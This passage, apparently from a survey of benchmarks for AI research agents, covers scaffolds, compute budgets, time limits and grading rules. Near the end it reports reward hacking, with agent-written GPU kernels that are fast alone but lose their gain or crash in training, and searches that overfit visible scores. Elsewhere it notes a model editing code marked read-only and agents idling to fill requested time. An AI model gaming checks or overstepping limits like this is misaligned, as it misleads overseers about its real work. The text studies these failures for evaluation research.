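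They also tested whether more information would help. On nine tasks, they compared the normal setup with three additions: a web search tool, detailed derivations and reasoning from the baseline papers, and background from textbooks and theoretical literature. The tasks covered optimization, graphs, reinforcement learning, computer vision and AI for science. One task was to find a better way to explore games with rare rewards, and another was to find a tighter mathematical bound on a neural network's error on new data.

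The gains were generally modest. Stronger models benefited somewhat, but ordinary rounds of testing and revision produced gains at least as large. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the agents' main difficulty is turning knowledge into testable hypotheses, rather than a lack of knowledge.

That conclusion is plausible for MLS-Bench, but extra reading has little chance to help there. The agents already have the complete code and results of the strongest baselines, and the models probably learned much of the relevant literature in training. Under the standard prompt, each web search also counts as an action, as edits and tests do, so an agent that searches five times has 15 of its 20 actions left for everything else. A modest net gain could therefore reflect a larger benefit from the information, partly offset by having fewer actions left to use it.

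The result also leaves open whether web access would matter much in AIRS-Bench, where agents receive no baseline code and no description of the best published method. Lupidi and colleagues allow internet access in both harnesses they use, so an agent may find the reference paper even though it is withheld. The task description also names the public repository that the dataset came from. If a dataset's test answers are public, an agent may be able to find them even though they were removed from its copy.

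The four agent solutions that beat the human reference scores show no sign of this kind of copying. Lupidi and colleagues describe how each one trained or combined models, and all four methods differ from those of the reference papers. But what agents can find online may differ between two runs, especially if the runs are months apart. To show whether this affected the results, a benchmark that allows web access would need to record the pages each agent opened.

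### Pretrained models

The choice of pretrained model can matter as much as anything the agent writes. Lupidi and colleagues report four AIRS-Bench tasks on which an agent beat the human reference at least once. On three of them, the agent's solution relied on pretrained models.

| Task | Human reference | Agent's result |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentence pairs (SICK), accuracy | 0.90, fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.93, fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3 combined |
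| Rating sentence similarity (SICK), rank correlation | 0.85, fine-tuned RoBERTa with a new loss | 0.89, two RoBERTa models and Sentence-BERT combined |
| Working out what an ambiguous word refers to (WinoGrande), accuracy | 0.85, fine-tuned T5-3B | 0.88, fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 |
| Forecasting time series from the Rideshare dataset, error (lower is better) | 1.185, general forecasting model | 1.153, small network trained for the task |

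The human reference for WinoGrande, for example, dates from 2020. The agent gained three percentage points with standard fine-tuning of DeBERTa-v3, which came out in 2021. Choosing a suitable model is a research skill, but the researchers who set the reference score could not have chosen this one. Some of the agent's advantage probably comes from a year of progress in pretrained models.

Lupidi and colleagues gave AIRS-Bench a store of older models, partly to avoid Hugging Face's download limits. The store does not make scores from different dates comparable, because agents may also download newer models. The same agent, run on WinoGrande a year later, could choose from a year's worth of new models. Its score might rise even though its language model, scaffold, instructions and time limit had not changed. Restricting agents to a fixed list of models would make the scores comparable, but it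 would also make the tasks less realistic, since researchers normally use the best model available.

Lupidi and colleagues acknowledge that agents can be tested under well-defined restrictions, or with most restrictions lifted to compare the best results. They chose restrictions so that later experiments could vary one factor at a time, and they note that agents might work more flexibly and efficiently without some of them. But their restrictions apply mainly to time and hardware. AIRS-Bench is closer to the unrestricted approach for pretrained models, so comparisons of agents should at least report which pretrained models each one used.

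### Credit for one idea or freedom to choose it

The main argument for tight limits is that they make a gain easier to explain. If two agents may change only the optimizer and everything else is the same, the difference between their scores comes from the optimizer code or from chance. Without such limits, readers could have mistaken the larger models in the size-cap experiment for better methods.

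However, even when a gain can be traced to one component, it can be unclear which idea within that component produced it. In the adversarial training task, GPT-5.4 changed how it generated distorted images, what the classifier should predict for them and how much weight each image received. Measuring what each change contributed would have taken four tests, one of the full method and one with each change removed, but the main experiments allow only three. Claude Opus 4.6 combined four known techniques in the quantization task, so if its score had improved, it would also have been unclear which technique was responsible.

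Tight limits also remove many of the decisions researchers usually make. Lyu and colleagues choose the problem, the data, the metric and the component before the agent starts. A researcher who wanted classifiers that withstand distortions might collect more images or change the architecture, but an agent in the adversarial training task can't do either because the data loaders and architectures are read-only. It also can't drop the problem for a more promising one.

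The most serious objection is that a scope just wide enough for existing methods could exclude methods that nobody has thought of yet. Lyu and colleagues reply that reproducing every strong baseline shows that the scope is "expressive enough for legitimate methods". The poor results with a wider scope also suggest that the normal scope was not limiting agents much.

This reply is stronger for some tasks than for others. It is fairly convincing for the task on attention kernels, the low-level code that performs a central calculation in language models. The agent may rewrite the whole kernel and the function that calls it. The evaluator checks that the output is accurate and measures the speed, without requiring any particular algorithm. Gemini 3.1 Pro used this freedom to try a way of loading data that suits the H100's memory hardware. The evaluation can be fair even if none of the three baselines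 loads data that way.

The reply fails for a task on generating robot actions efficiently. A diffusion model produces each action in a series of steps, and the aim is to get good actions from few steps. The three baselines are existing solvers, so the agent can reproduce them by changing the solver's name and the number of steps in a configuration file. The published scope, three lines in that file, meets the rule exactly but leaves no room to write a new solver.

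Gemini 3.1 Pro tried several settings and submitted an existing solver with three steps. Expert reviewers called this the expected result of such a narrow scope, but the benchmark's standard prompt requires a novel algorithm and excludes hyperparameter tuning. GPT-5.4 wrote something more original, but it changed the training code, which the task description lists as read-only. Either the agent's actual scope was wider than described, or the software did not enforce the limit. Either way, the two models' scores are not a reliable comparison of methods within one scope.

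The fixed evaluation code can also rule out a method that the editable scope allows. In the quantization task, GPT-5.4 trained the model to work with a learned scale for rounding its weights. According to the expert review, the final evaluation ignored that scale and calculated a new one from the largest weights, which discarded most of the benefit of the training. The reviewers could not tell whether the method or the evaluation caused the poor result. LSQ, one of the baselines, also learns its scale, so it is worth checking whether the evaluation handles it correctly.

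These examples show that reproducing the baselines does not establish that a scope has room for new methods, though they come from a few of the 140 tasks and do not show that most scopes are too narrow. Designers could test for room more directly by leaving out the newest baseline when they set the scope, then checking whether it fits. For the optimizer task, they could set the scope using AdamW and Lion, then check whether Muon fits. If the newest method often failed to fit, future methods probably would too.

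The wider-scope experiment is also inconclusive. It shows that the agents tested made poor use of the extra freedom, but the additional code may still have allowed better methods. Later models may use that freedom better. Benchmark designers could check this by running the same tasks with both a narrow and a wide scope and reporting the scores separately. The narrow-scope scores would compare agents' ability to improve one component, and the difference between the two scores would show whether agents benefit from more choice. This would roughly double the computation required, and the agent would still not choose the problem. Only more open-ended evaluations can test that choice. Lyu and colleagues call for evaluations that give agents more freedom to pursue open-ended questions while remaining rigorous.

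## Tools, time and compute given to the agent

Two agents given the same task files and allowed to edit the same code can still have very different chances of success. One may draft dozens of programs while the other keeps revising a single one, or one may stop after ten minutes while the other works all day. A score therefore measures the combination of model, scaffold, tools and budget, and changing any of the four can change which agent scores higher.

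### One model, several scaffolds

In AIRS-Bench, Lupidi and colleagues ran GPT-4o and CWM, a Meta coding model, with three scaffolds. The one-shot scaffold lets the model draft a single solution. In ReAct, a linear scaffold, the model reasons, acts and reads the result before deciding on its next step. The third is the greedy scaffold from the SICK example, a form of tree search. The table gives the average normalized scores.

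| Model | One-shot | ReAct | Greedy tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWM | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.31 |

CWM looks much better than GPT-4o with ReAct, the linear scaffold, but GPT-4o is slightly ahead with tree search. The better scaffold also depends on the model. ReAct narrowly beat tree search for CWM but clearly lost to it for GPT-4o.

CWM's result is narrow largely because its tree-search runs failed more often. It produced a valid submission in 91% of its ReAct runs but only 73% of its tree-search runs, and failed runs count as zero. If failures were spread evenly across tasks, dividing each average by the share of valid runs gives the average score of a valid run, about 0.33 for ReAct and 0.40 for tree search. Tree search therefore seems to have found better solutions for CWM too when it produced a valid submission. The harnesses' different prompts may also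 explain part of the gap.

A scaffold can also hide a difference between models. With one attempt each, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.16 and the smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 0.08, but with tree search both scored 0.40.

### Standard tools and reported costs

An agent that searches a better library of papers than another may score higher even if it reasons no better. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by supplying standard tools for its 11 benchmarks, which contain more than 2,400 problems covering literature search, coding, data analysis and complete research projects. The standard search tool returns only papers from before a cutoff date, so a later paper can't give away an answer. A standard notebook runs the agent's code.

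Agents may use their own tools, but the leaderboard then labels them as having a custom interface or fully custom tools. Asta v0, the best agent to attempt the whole suite, scored 53.0% with fully custom tools, while ReAct with GPT-5 scored 44.0% with the standard ones. The nine-point lead therefore shows that Asta v0 is the stronger complete system, but not that it plans or reasons better.

AstaBench also reports what each agent spent on language models. It logs token usage and converts it to dollars with a frozen price list, so a later price cut doesn't make newer entries look more efficient. When the list changes, Bragg and colleagues recalculate every cost. ReAct with GPT-5-mini scored 32% at $0.04 per problem, less than a tenth of what the best agents cost. Gemini Flash and Llama Scout cost 3 to 25 times less per token than o3 or Claude Sonnet, yet a ReAct agent could cost twice as much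 to run with the cheaper models, because they took more steps or got stuck in loops.

The suite provides more evidence that models and scaffolds interact. In one of its benchmarks, agents set up and run machine-learning experiments from published code. ReAct scored 24.8 percentage points higher on it with GPT-5 than with o3, while Smolagents Coder, which acts by writing code, did notably worse with GPT-5. Several specialized agents also did worse with the newer model. Bragg and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for ReAct-style work. They did not test this, but the results show that comparing two models in the same scaffold is biased if the scaffold suits one of them better.

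### Search strategies on equal terms

In FML-bench, Zou and colleagues give all agents the same model and code editor and allow each run 100 steps. A step is one execution of the task's validation command, so thinking and editing between experiments do not count towards the limit. Six agents each attempted the 18 tasks three times, for a total of 324 runs. The improvement in the table is a share of the metric's full range, so 0.19 on an accuracy task would mean a gain of 19 percentage points.

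| Agent | Search strategy | Mean improvement | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages, with a written journal | 0.193 | 1.4 million |
| Autoresearch | Greedy: keeps a change only if the validation result improves | 0.192 | 1.7 million |
| AIDE | Tree search that alternates between improving and debugging | 0.178 | 1.7 million |
| OpenEvolve | Evolution of a population of programs | 0.151 | 0.9 million |
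| The AI Scientist v1 | Separate ideas, each developed on its own | 0.132 | 2.3 million |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 | 1.1 million |

The simplest strategy almost tied with the most complex one. Zou and colleagues explain this by how often small changes help on a given task. Greedy search improves quickly when many small changes help, but it gets stuck when few do, because it discards any change that doesn't bring an immediate improvement. Autoresearch gained 0.575 on a privacy task where AIRA gained 0.011, but only 0.003 on an image-representation task where The AI Scientist v2 gained 0.113.

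To test the explanation, Zou and colleagues built AdaptiveSearch, which starts greedily and opens several branches when progress stalls. It averaged 0.208, the highest of any agent. That is encouraging, but its lead over The AI Scientist v2 is small. A change of 0.27 on a single task would erase it, and the three runs of The AI Scientist v2 on one continual-learning task had a standard deviation of 0.34. They also designed AdaptiveSearch after seeing how the other agents did on the same 18 tasks, so new tasks would provide a stronger test.

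The near tie at the top also depends on the budget. The AI Scientist v2 made about 30% of its gains in the second half of the run, compared with 19% for Autoresearch, and first beat the baseline after 16 steps on average, compared with 9. Autoresearch would probably have had a clear lead with 50 steps, while The AI Scientist v2 might have had one with 200. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed step budget may affect the rankings.

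They also found no association between improvement and the number of tokens or hours a run used. Larger budgets could still help, since every agent had the same 100 experiments and average token use differed by a factor of only about 2.5.

### Experts and agents in RE-Bench

METR's RE-Bench compared agents with people at several time budgets. Its seven tasks are open-ended machine-learning engineering problems. They range from optimizing GPU kernels to fine-tuning language models, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a podcast interview with METR researcher Neev Parikh. Sixty-one human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at the tasks.

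With a total of two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and at 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agents. The agents progressed quickly at first, but the experts gained more from additional time. Taken alone, the two-hour and 32-hour results would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether agents or experts are better at this work.

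Some of the three results are harder to interpret than others. The experts had planned for eight hours, so the two-hour comparison measures them a quarter of the way through, when some had probably spent their time reading code or preparing a longer experiment. The initial solution also scores zero on RE-Bench, so a ratio of four can correspond to a small absolute difference if the experts had barely improved it. The 32-hour human score combines separate eight-hour attempts, so it does not show what one expert would achieve in 32 hours on the same solution.

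The agents date from 2024, and newer ones do better. In April 2025, METR reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had shown "impressive AI R&D capabilities" on some RE-Bench tasks. Those tasks give the model its true score as it works, which makes it easier to tell good ideas from bad ones. The experts' advantage at 32 hours is the result most likely to be out of date by the end of 2026, because newer models make better use of large budgets in other kinds of work.

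### Keeping the best of several runs

RE-Bench reached its longer time totals with best-of-k scoring, which gives an agent *k* separate runs and keeps the highest score. A total of 32 hours could be four eight-hour runs or 16 two-hour runs. Splitting the same total into more runs gives the agent more chances of a lucky start but less time to build on one.

For a pass-or-fail task, suppose that each run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds is

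1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

This formula can greatly overstate the gain over a whole benchmark. GPT-4o won a medal in 8.7% of MLE-bench contests with one attempt. If that had been its chance in every contest, six attempts would have produced a medal in 42% of them. The actual figure was 17.0%, probably because its chances varied widely between contests. An agent with a 50% chance in 17.4% of contests and no chance in the rest would also average 8.7% with one attempt, and it would reach 17.1% with six. Repeated runs make success more reliable on tasks the agent can sometimes solve, but they help little on the others.

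Best-of-k also favors agents whose scores vary more. If one agent scores 0.4 on every run and another scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 on four runs, the steady agent has the higher mean, 0.40 to 0.35. But the erratic agent has the higher estimated best-of-two score, 0.53 to 0.40. Its estimate is the average of the higher scores from the six possible pairs of runs. Best-of-k suits research in which one good result is enough and failed runs do little harm. The mean is better for predicting the result of a single run.

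If the grader uses the final test to pick the agent's best run, the agent gets credit for a choice it might not have made. FML-bench avoids this by choosing the version with the best validation result and testing it once.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much models gain from being told whether their answers are right. Models could submit several answers in a run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the extra submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. In the runs without feedback, counting only the first or last answer lowered success rates on most of the five benchmarks.

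### What larger token budgets reveal

The paper by McFadyen and colleagues is part of a wider study. AISI's July 2026 summary, *More compute, more capability*, argues that evaluators should report capability as a curve over the compute an agent may use. Extra compute had the largest effects on cybersecurity tasks. About 8% of the tasks in one suite were solved only when agents could use at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million.

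AISI also estimated each model's time horizon, defined here as how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' horizon from about two hours to 14. The trend across models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A government that tracked progress with the smaller budget would have underestimated both how capable the models were and how fast they were improving.

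A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first because longer tasks need more tokens. The benchmark then counts these tasks as failures, even if the agent was on its way to a solution. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly as a power of the time a person needs, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the tokens by about 1.6 to 2. On one simulated cyberattack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

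The gains were much smaller on some other benchmarks. The table shows the average gains across six models when McFadyen and colleagues exceeded the budgets that evaluators typically use.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Largest budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
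| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large. When AISI started from 1 million tokens instead, increasing the budget to 10 million raised performance on them by about 25%. HealthBench's typical budget is small, but a much larger one still made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when agents can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

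Larger budgets mostly widened the gap between newer and older models. The time horizon of one recent model rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours, while older models gained less. Budget therefore affects the apparent size of a model's lead more than the ranking. But newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the suite.

None of these benchmarks tests machine-learning research, where each check may require hours of training. The curves show that a limited budget can make an agent seem less capable than it is, but not how much AIRS-Bench or FML-bench scores would rise with ten times the tokens.

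### When the order changes

An invented example shows how a budget can decide a ranking. Suppose that agent A quickly adapts a familiar method, while agent B first builds a test system and then explores more widely. After *t* hours, their scores are

A(*t*) = 0.5*t* / (*t* + 1) and B(*t*) = 0.9*t* / (*t* + 8).

| Budget | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.25 | 0.10 | A |
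| 2 hours | 0.33 | 0.18 | A |
| 8 hours | 0.44 | 0.45 | B, barely |
| 32 hours | 0.48 | 0.72 | B |

The curves cross after seven hours and 45 minutes, so a benchmark that stops at two hours would have a different winner from one that stops at 32 hours, even though both measurements would be correct.

Such reversals also occur in real measurements. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) gave four open models between 64 and 4,096 tokens to answer questions. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B led gpt-oss-20b by 62.4% to 48.6% at 256 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, gpt-oss-20b led with 94.9%, ahead of Qwen3 32B with 91.7%. On graduate-level science questions, the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, led at 512 tokens but not at 1,024.

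Some of these changes happened because the limit cut off some answers. On competition mathematics with 4,096 tokens, gpt-oss-20b had the best overall score, but Qwen3 32B was best on the problems where all four models had finished. Guedes de Souza and Panisson consider both results legitimate, because one measures whether a model can answer within the limit and the other measures whether it can answer given enough room. The experiment used single answers with very tight limits, so it shows that reversals can happen but not how common they are among research agents.

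The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives a reason to expect fewer reversals between models of different sizes. The institute found that models trained with more compute score higher at any inference budget (the compute they use while answering). Making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute. If this holds for research agents, their curves are more likely to cross because of different scaffolds or search strategies than because one model is larger. The result for Llama 3 8B suggests that this pattern breaks down when limits are very tight.

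### Letting agents manage their own budget

More compute helps only if the agent uses it well. Lyu and colleagues tested this on MLS-Bench tasks with quick experiments by having Gemini 3.1 Pro either write many independent first proposals or go through more rounds of testing and revision. Both approaches often raised the best score on simpler tasks, but the gains soon levelled off. On a harder deep-learning task, the best score stayed below that of the strongest human method.

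More elaborate searches could even make the final method worse. Lyu and colleagues gave Gemini an evolutionary search and trained a smaller Qwen model on feedback from its own experiments. In both cases the model could see results from two of the three evaluation settings. Scores on the visible settings held steady or rose, while scores on the hidden setting fell, because the searches had fitted the methods to the visible settings. A budget curve based on those settings would not have shown the decline.

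In another experiment, five models chose how to divide their compute on five tasks about training language models. On these tasks, each of the usual three tests trains a model with 345 million parameters. Lyu and colleagues turned the compute for two of these tests into a budget that agents could spend on models of 51, 124, 199 or 345 million parameters, for as many training tokens as they chose. They measured the cost of a test as

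compute = number of parameters × number of training tokens.

At an equal number of training tokens, two full tests use as much compute as about 13 tests of the smallest model. An agent could therefore screen many ideas on the smallest model or run the two full tests as before, but performance generally fell. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its budget, while Claude Opus 4.6 used a lot of compute and did worse.

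Lyu and colleagues conclude that the models lack the judgment to choose informative experiments. The result supports this, since the change only gave the agents more options. But small models can also mislead both agents and human researchers about what works at full size, and five tasks are too few to rank the models on this skill.

Agents also have to manage a time budget. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents to work for a given period, from about a minute to 60 hours, on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, including replicating papers and post-training language models. Each agent ran in its developer's harness, Codex for the OpenAI models and Claude Code for Anthropic's.

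| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 5.0 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 1.9 times |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need. It usually ran past the shortest requested times and stopped before the longest. Most of the difference between Fable and Astra remained when Fable was moved to Codex and Astra to Claude Code, so it comes mainly from the models.

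Agents that kept to the requested time did not always spend it on new work. Of 158 Astra runs whose transcripts Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, 14 included a deliberate sleep after the agent appeared to have finished, and in 74 it rechecked earlier work. The longest requested time was typically 16 times the shortest, but it raised the score on only about a quarter of tasks and left it unchanged on nearly two thirds. When asked how long a task would take, the agents usually overestimated, and Astra's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9.

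The experiment told the agents how long to work but did not enforce a deadline, so it does not show how they behave when a harness will stop them. It does show that agents allowed the same amount of time may do different amounts of work. If one agent stops after two of its 24 hours, its score reflects its decision to stop as well as its research ability. That is fair if users will also let the agent decide when to stop. To find out what it could do with the full 24 hours, a benchmark would have to prompt it to continue, as AIDE does in MLE-bench.

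### Equal time, equal tokens or equal money

Each common rule for a fair comparison answers a different practical question.

| Held equal | Question it answers | What can tilt the result |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Which agent gets further by a deadline? | Faster servers, or several runs in parallel |
| Tokens | Which agent gets more from the same amount of reading and writing? | A larger model uses more computing power per token |
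| Money | Which agent should a buyer with a fixed budget choose? | Price changes and discounts |
| Number of experiments | Which agent chooses better experiments? | Unlimited thinking between experiments |

The comparison between the two invented agents can depend heavily on the rule. Suppose that each hour A uses 2 million tokens and costs $5, while B, which runs on a larger model, uses 1 million tokens and costs $20.

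| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours each | 0.43 | 0.39 | A |
| 12 million tokens each | 0.43 after 6 hours | 0.54 after 12 hours | B |
| $120 each | 0.48 after 24 hours | 0.39 after 6 hours | A |
| $600 each | 0.50 after 120 hours | 0.71 after 30 hours | B |

If B's price fell by half, $120 would buy it 12 hours and it would win that comparison too, with 0.54, even though neither agent had become better at research. AstaBench's frozen price list prevents a price cut from looking like progress, but a buyer needs current prices.

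Real costs differ as much as these invented ones. AgentTime asked all three agents to work for the same periods, but at list prices the runs cost about $3,000 for Sol, $9,000 for Fable and $12,000 for Astra. Astra kept time better than Sol but cost four times as much. In FML-bench, where all agents ran the same number of experiments, The AI Scientist v1 used the most tokens and tied for last place.

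An agent doing machine-learning research uses compute both for its own reasoning and for training models. AIRS-Bench limits every run to 24 hours on one chip but doesn't limit tokens, so an agent can use an expensive language model without penalty. AstaBench's dollar figures include calls to language models but not the hardware on which experiments run. A laboratory deciding how to spend a research budget needs the sum of both costs. If training makes up most of that total, paying more for a language model that wastes fewer experiments could save money overall.

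A benchmark can serve several of these purposes if it logs time, tokens, spending and the best solution so far throughout each run. Readers can then compare the agents at whatever budget matters to them. McFadyen and colleagues build their curves this way, from runs with very large limits. But the low end of such a curve can understate what an agent would achieve under a short limit, just as RE-Bench's two-hour figure may understate what experts could do in two hours, because they had planned for eight. An agent told it has two hours may skip the groundwork and submit something simple, so a fair test of short budgets needs separate short runs.

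## How a finished run is graded

When an agent's budget runs out, it may leave a file of predictions, a repository of code, or nothing that works. The grader checks whether it can score the submission, measures the result on data or workloads that the agent has not seen, and applies a rule for missing or broken submissions. Benchmarks differ on all of this, so the same unfinished run can get zero from one grader and half marks from another.

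### Counting a failed run as zero

An AIRS-Bench run ends without a score if the agent submits no solution or submits a file from which the scoring script can't compute a number. Lupidi and colleagues count both cases as zero, so an agent's average reflects both how often it produces a scorable submission and how good those submissions are.

GPT-4o, run with the linear ReAct scaffold, had an average score of 0.18 over the 20 tasks, as did Devstral, a small coding model run with greedy tree search. But GPT-4o produced a valid submission in 80% of its runs and Devstral in only 50%. If each agent's failures were spread evenly across the tasks, GPT-4o's valid runs averaged about 0.23 and Devstral's about 0.36. Someone who can easily restart a failed run would probably prefer the Devstral agent, while someone who needs a usable result from a single attempt might prefer GPT-4o.

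Leaving out failed runs would let an agent raise its average by finishing only the easy tasks. Lupidi and colleagues publish the share of valid runs alongside the average score. Scoring a failed run as zero is a mild penalty, because zero on this scale is also the score of the worst valid solution that any agent submitted for the task.

The AIRS-Bench paper gives two overall rates of valid submissions, 55.1% and 59.3%. The first is the average of the 14 agents' rates, with each agent counting equally. The paper describes the second as an average over all runs and agents, which probably means that it pools the runs, giving more weight to agents with more runs. If one agent succeeds in 20% of 10 runs and another in 80% of 30 runs, the average of their rates is 50%, but 26 of the 40 runs succeeded, which is 65%. The two AIRS-Bench figures could differ for the same reason, since ten runs per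 task was a minimum and some agents may have had more.

The six agents that could draft only one solution averaged 25%, while the eight that could revise their work averaged 78%, so the overall figure doesn't describe a typical agent. Testing fewer agents limited to one draft would have raised it without making any agent more reliable.

### FrontierCS 2: beating the original code on every measure

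AIRS-Bench compares predictions with hidden answers, which works when a task has one metric. But much research code has to be fast and accurate and use little memory. In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) grade such code against the version the original researchers released. The benchmark has 48 tasks in 13 areas of computer science, from machine learning to databases and robotics. To make all but one of the tasks, the team removed the part of a paper's code that implemented its contribution and kept that part as the reference.

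One task comes from SVG-EAR, a method that speeds up video generation by calculating some parts of the attention step exactly and estimating the rest. The agent receives the repository with some functions deleted and has to write them. The code still names and calls these functions. The agent has five hours and can submit changes at any time to a separate judging program, which returns a score on a set of development workloads. At the end, the agent chooses one submission, and the program tests only that one on a final set, which adds workloads the agent has never seen, such as new queries or input graphs.

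A run passes only if its final submission meets the threshold for every metric on every hidden workload. Each metric has its own threshold, set relative to the original code. For SVG-EAR, the new code must take at most 96% of the original's time, but its scores on three measures of image quality only have to stay close to the original's. One of these, a signal-to-noise ratio, may be up to 0.25 decibels worse.

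Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest pass rate of the 12 agents tested, at 58%, or about 28 of the 48 tasks. Every other agent passed fewer than half, and all 12 agents failed the same 16 tasks. Each agent attempted each task once, so an agent that narrowly failed a task might have passed it on another attempt. Runs without a final submission count as failures, including two in which the model's provider refused the request.

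The judging program also gives each final submission a score from 0 to 100, using a formula specific to the task. Most runs that outscored the original on this scale still failed, because they missed a threshold somewhere. A task on compressing a language model's working memory shows how this can happen. The score for each article is

score = share of questions answered correctly × (0.75 + 0.25*e*), where *e* = 0.5 + log₁₀(*r*) / 6, kept between 0 and 1,

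and *r* is the speed relative to the original. If the original answered 80% of questions correctly, it would score 0.80 × 0.875, or 70.0 out of 100. An agent whose code was ten times as fast but answered only 77% correctly would score 70.6, assuming it used no more memory. It would have the higher score, but it would fail if the threshold allowed a loss of only two percentage points.

The strict rule can also reject work that many researchers would consider an improvement. No run passed the SVG-EAR task. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with code that was faster than the original on every clip and, on average, closer to the exact calculation. It failed because image quality fell outside the permitted band on two clips. That is a real defect for someone who needs every video to look right, but the average may matter more to someone looking for a promising research idea.

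A pass can also hide large differences between solutions. In a task on private database lookups, most agents passed, but Muse Wonder 1.0 saved far more data than any other passing run by replacing a long list of values in each reply with two checksums. GPT-6.1 Sol still scored slightly higher with a much smaller saving. Mang and colleagues found the checksum idea only by reading the submitted code. In another task, on a circuit that schedules network packets, Claude Opus 5.5's design scored highest because it was fast, although it was the largest of the three passing circuits. The scoring formula leaves out circuit size, which matters to anyone building the hardware.

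### When a better visible score is a worse result

An agent needs some feedback to improve its work, but the more it uses one test, the more likely it is to produce something that suits only that test. MLS-Bench shows this with the evolutionary search and the further training mentioned earlier. Both held or raised scores on two visible settings while scores on a hidden third setting fell. Both also had many chances to find changes that happened to help on the visible settings. The search could run for 80 rounds with a population of up to 60 programs, and the training ran for 50 rounds on attempts made in groups of four.

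Ordinary revision, with at most three tests per run, had a better outcome. Lyu and colleagues marked one setting in each task as unlike the others and compared scores on it with scores on the rest. For most models, especially the strong ones, the gap between these scores was smaller in the final submission than in the first proposal. This suggests that revising a method in response to results is not harmful in itself. The difference in outcome may be due to the number of tests or the method of search, and the training experiment covered only two tasks.

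The hidden setting matters because scores on the visible settings can rise while overall performance falls. Suppose a method scores 0.50 on all three settings, and a long search raises the two visible scores to 0.55 while the hidden score falls to 0.35. The visible average rises by 10%, but the average over all three falls to 0.48, or to 0.47 with the geometric mean that MLS-Bench uses.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote the code of a research agent and tested each version on a set of tasks. The agent could see one score as it worked, but the system kept a rewrite only if it improved the average score on hidden data. Over three experiments, about a quarter of the scored rewrites that the system rejected had beaten the current version on the visible score. Selecting on the visible score could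 therefore have kept many changes that did not help. Some of these rejections may have been mistakes, though, because the hidden scores varied from run to run.

Hidden data also becomes a less reliable test when researchers use it repeatedly to select a winner. In the main experiment, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the hidden average from 0.703 to 0.778. Part of that gain could be luck, because the selection favoured rewrites that happened to score well. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the final agent on four other benchmarks that were not used in the selection. It outperformed the starting agent on all four, which is much better evidence that the rewrites were useful.

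They also compared two ways of measuring the speed of GPU kernels, small programs that do a single calculation on a graphics chip. Agents tried to make each kernel fast when it ran alone. The researchers then put the finished kernels into programs that train language and image models, where speed has practical value. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster alone and then lost over half of that gain in training or crashed. Reward hacking means raising a score without a matching gain in what the score stands for.

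| Agent | Cases counted as reward hacking | Approximate number out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 |
| Halfway through the rewrites | 39% | 15 |
| Final agent | 32% | 12 |
| Agent developed by people | 39% | 15 |

In nearly a third of cases, even the best of these agents produced a kernel that crashed or lost most of its visible speed gain. The fall from 21 such cases to 12 is encouraging, especially since the system never selected for it. But the final agent had only three fewer than the human-built one, a difference that could easily be chance.

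The count may also include legitimate kernels. If a kernel accounts for 10% of a training program's running time, doubling its speed cuts the program's total running time by only 5%. If the researchers timed the whole program, a good kernel could therefore lose most of its apparent gain. The result is strong evidence that a kernel's speedup in isolation is a poor guide to its speedup in use, but weaker evidence that agents were exploiting the test.

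A hidden test has to resemble real use to catch failures that appear only there. New random inputs would expose a kernel that worked only on the inputs used in development, but not one that was fast alone and slow in a training program, because the test would still run the kernel alone.

### Rubrics: dividing a paper into items

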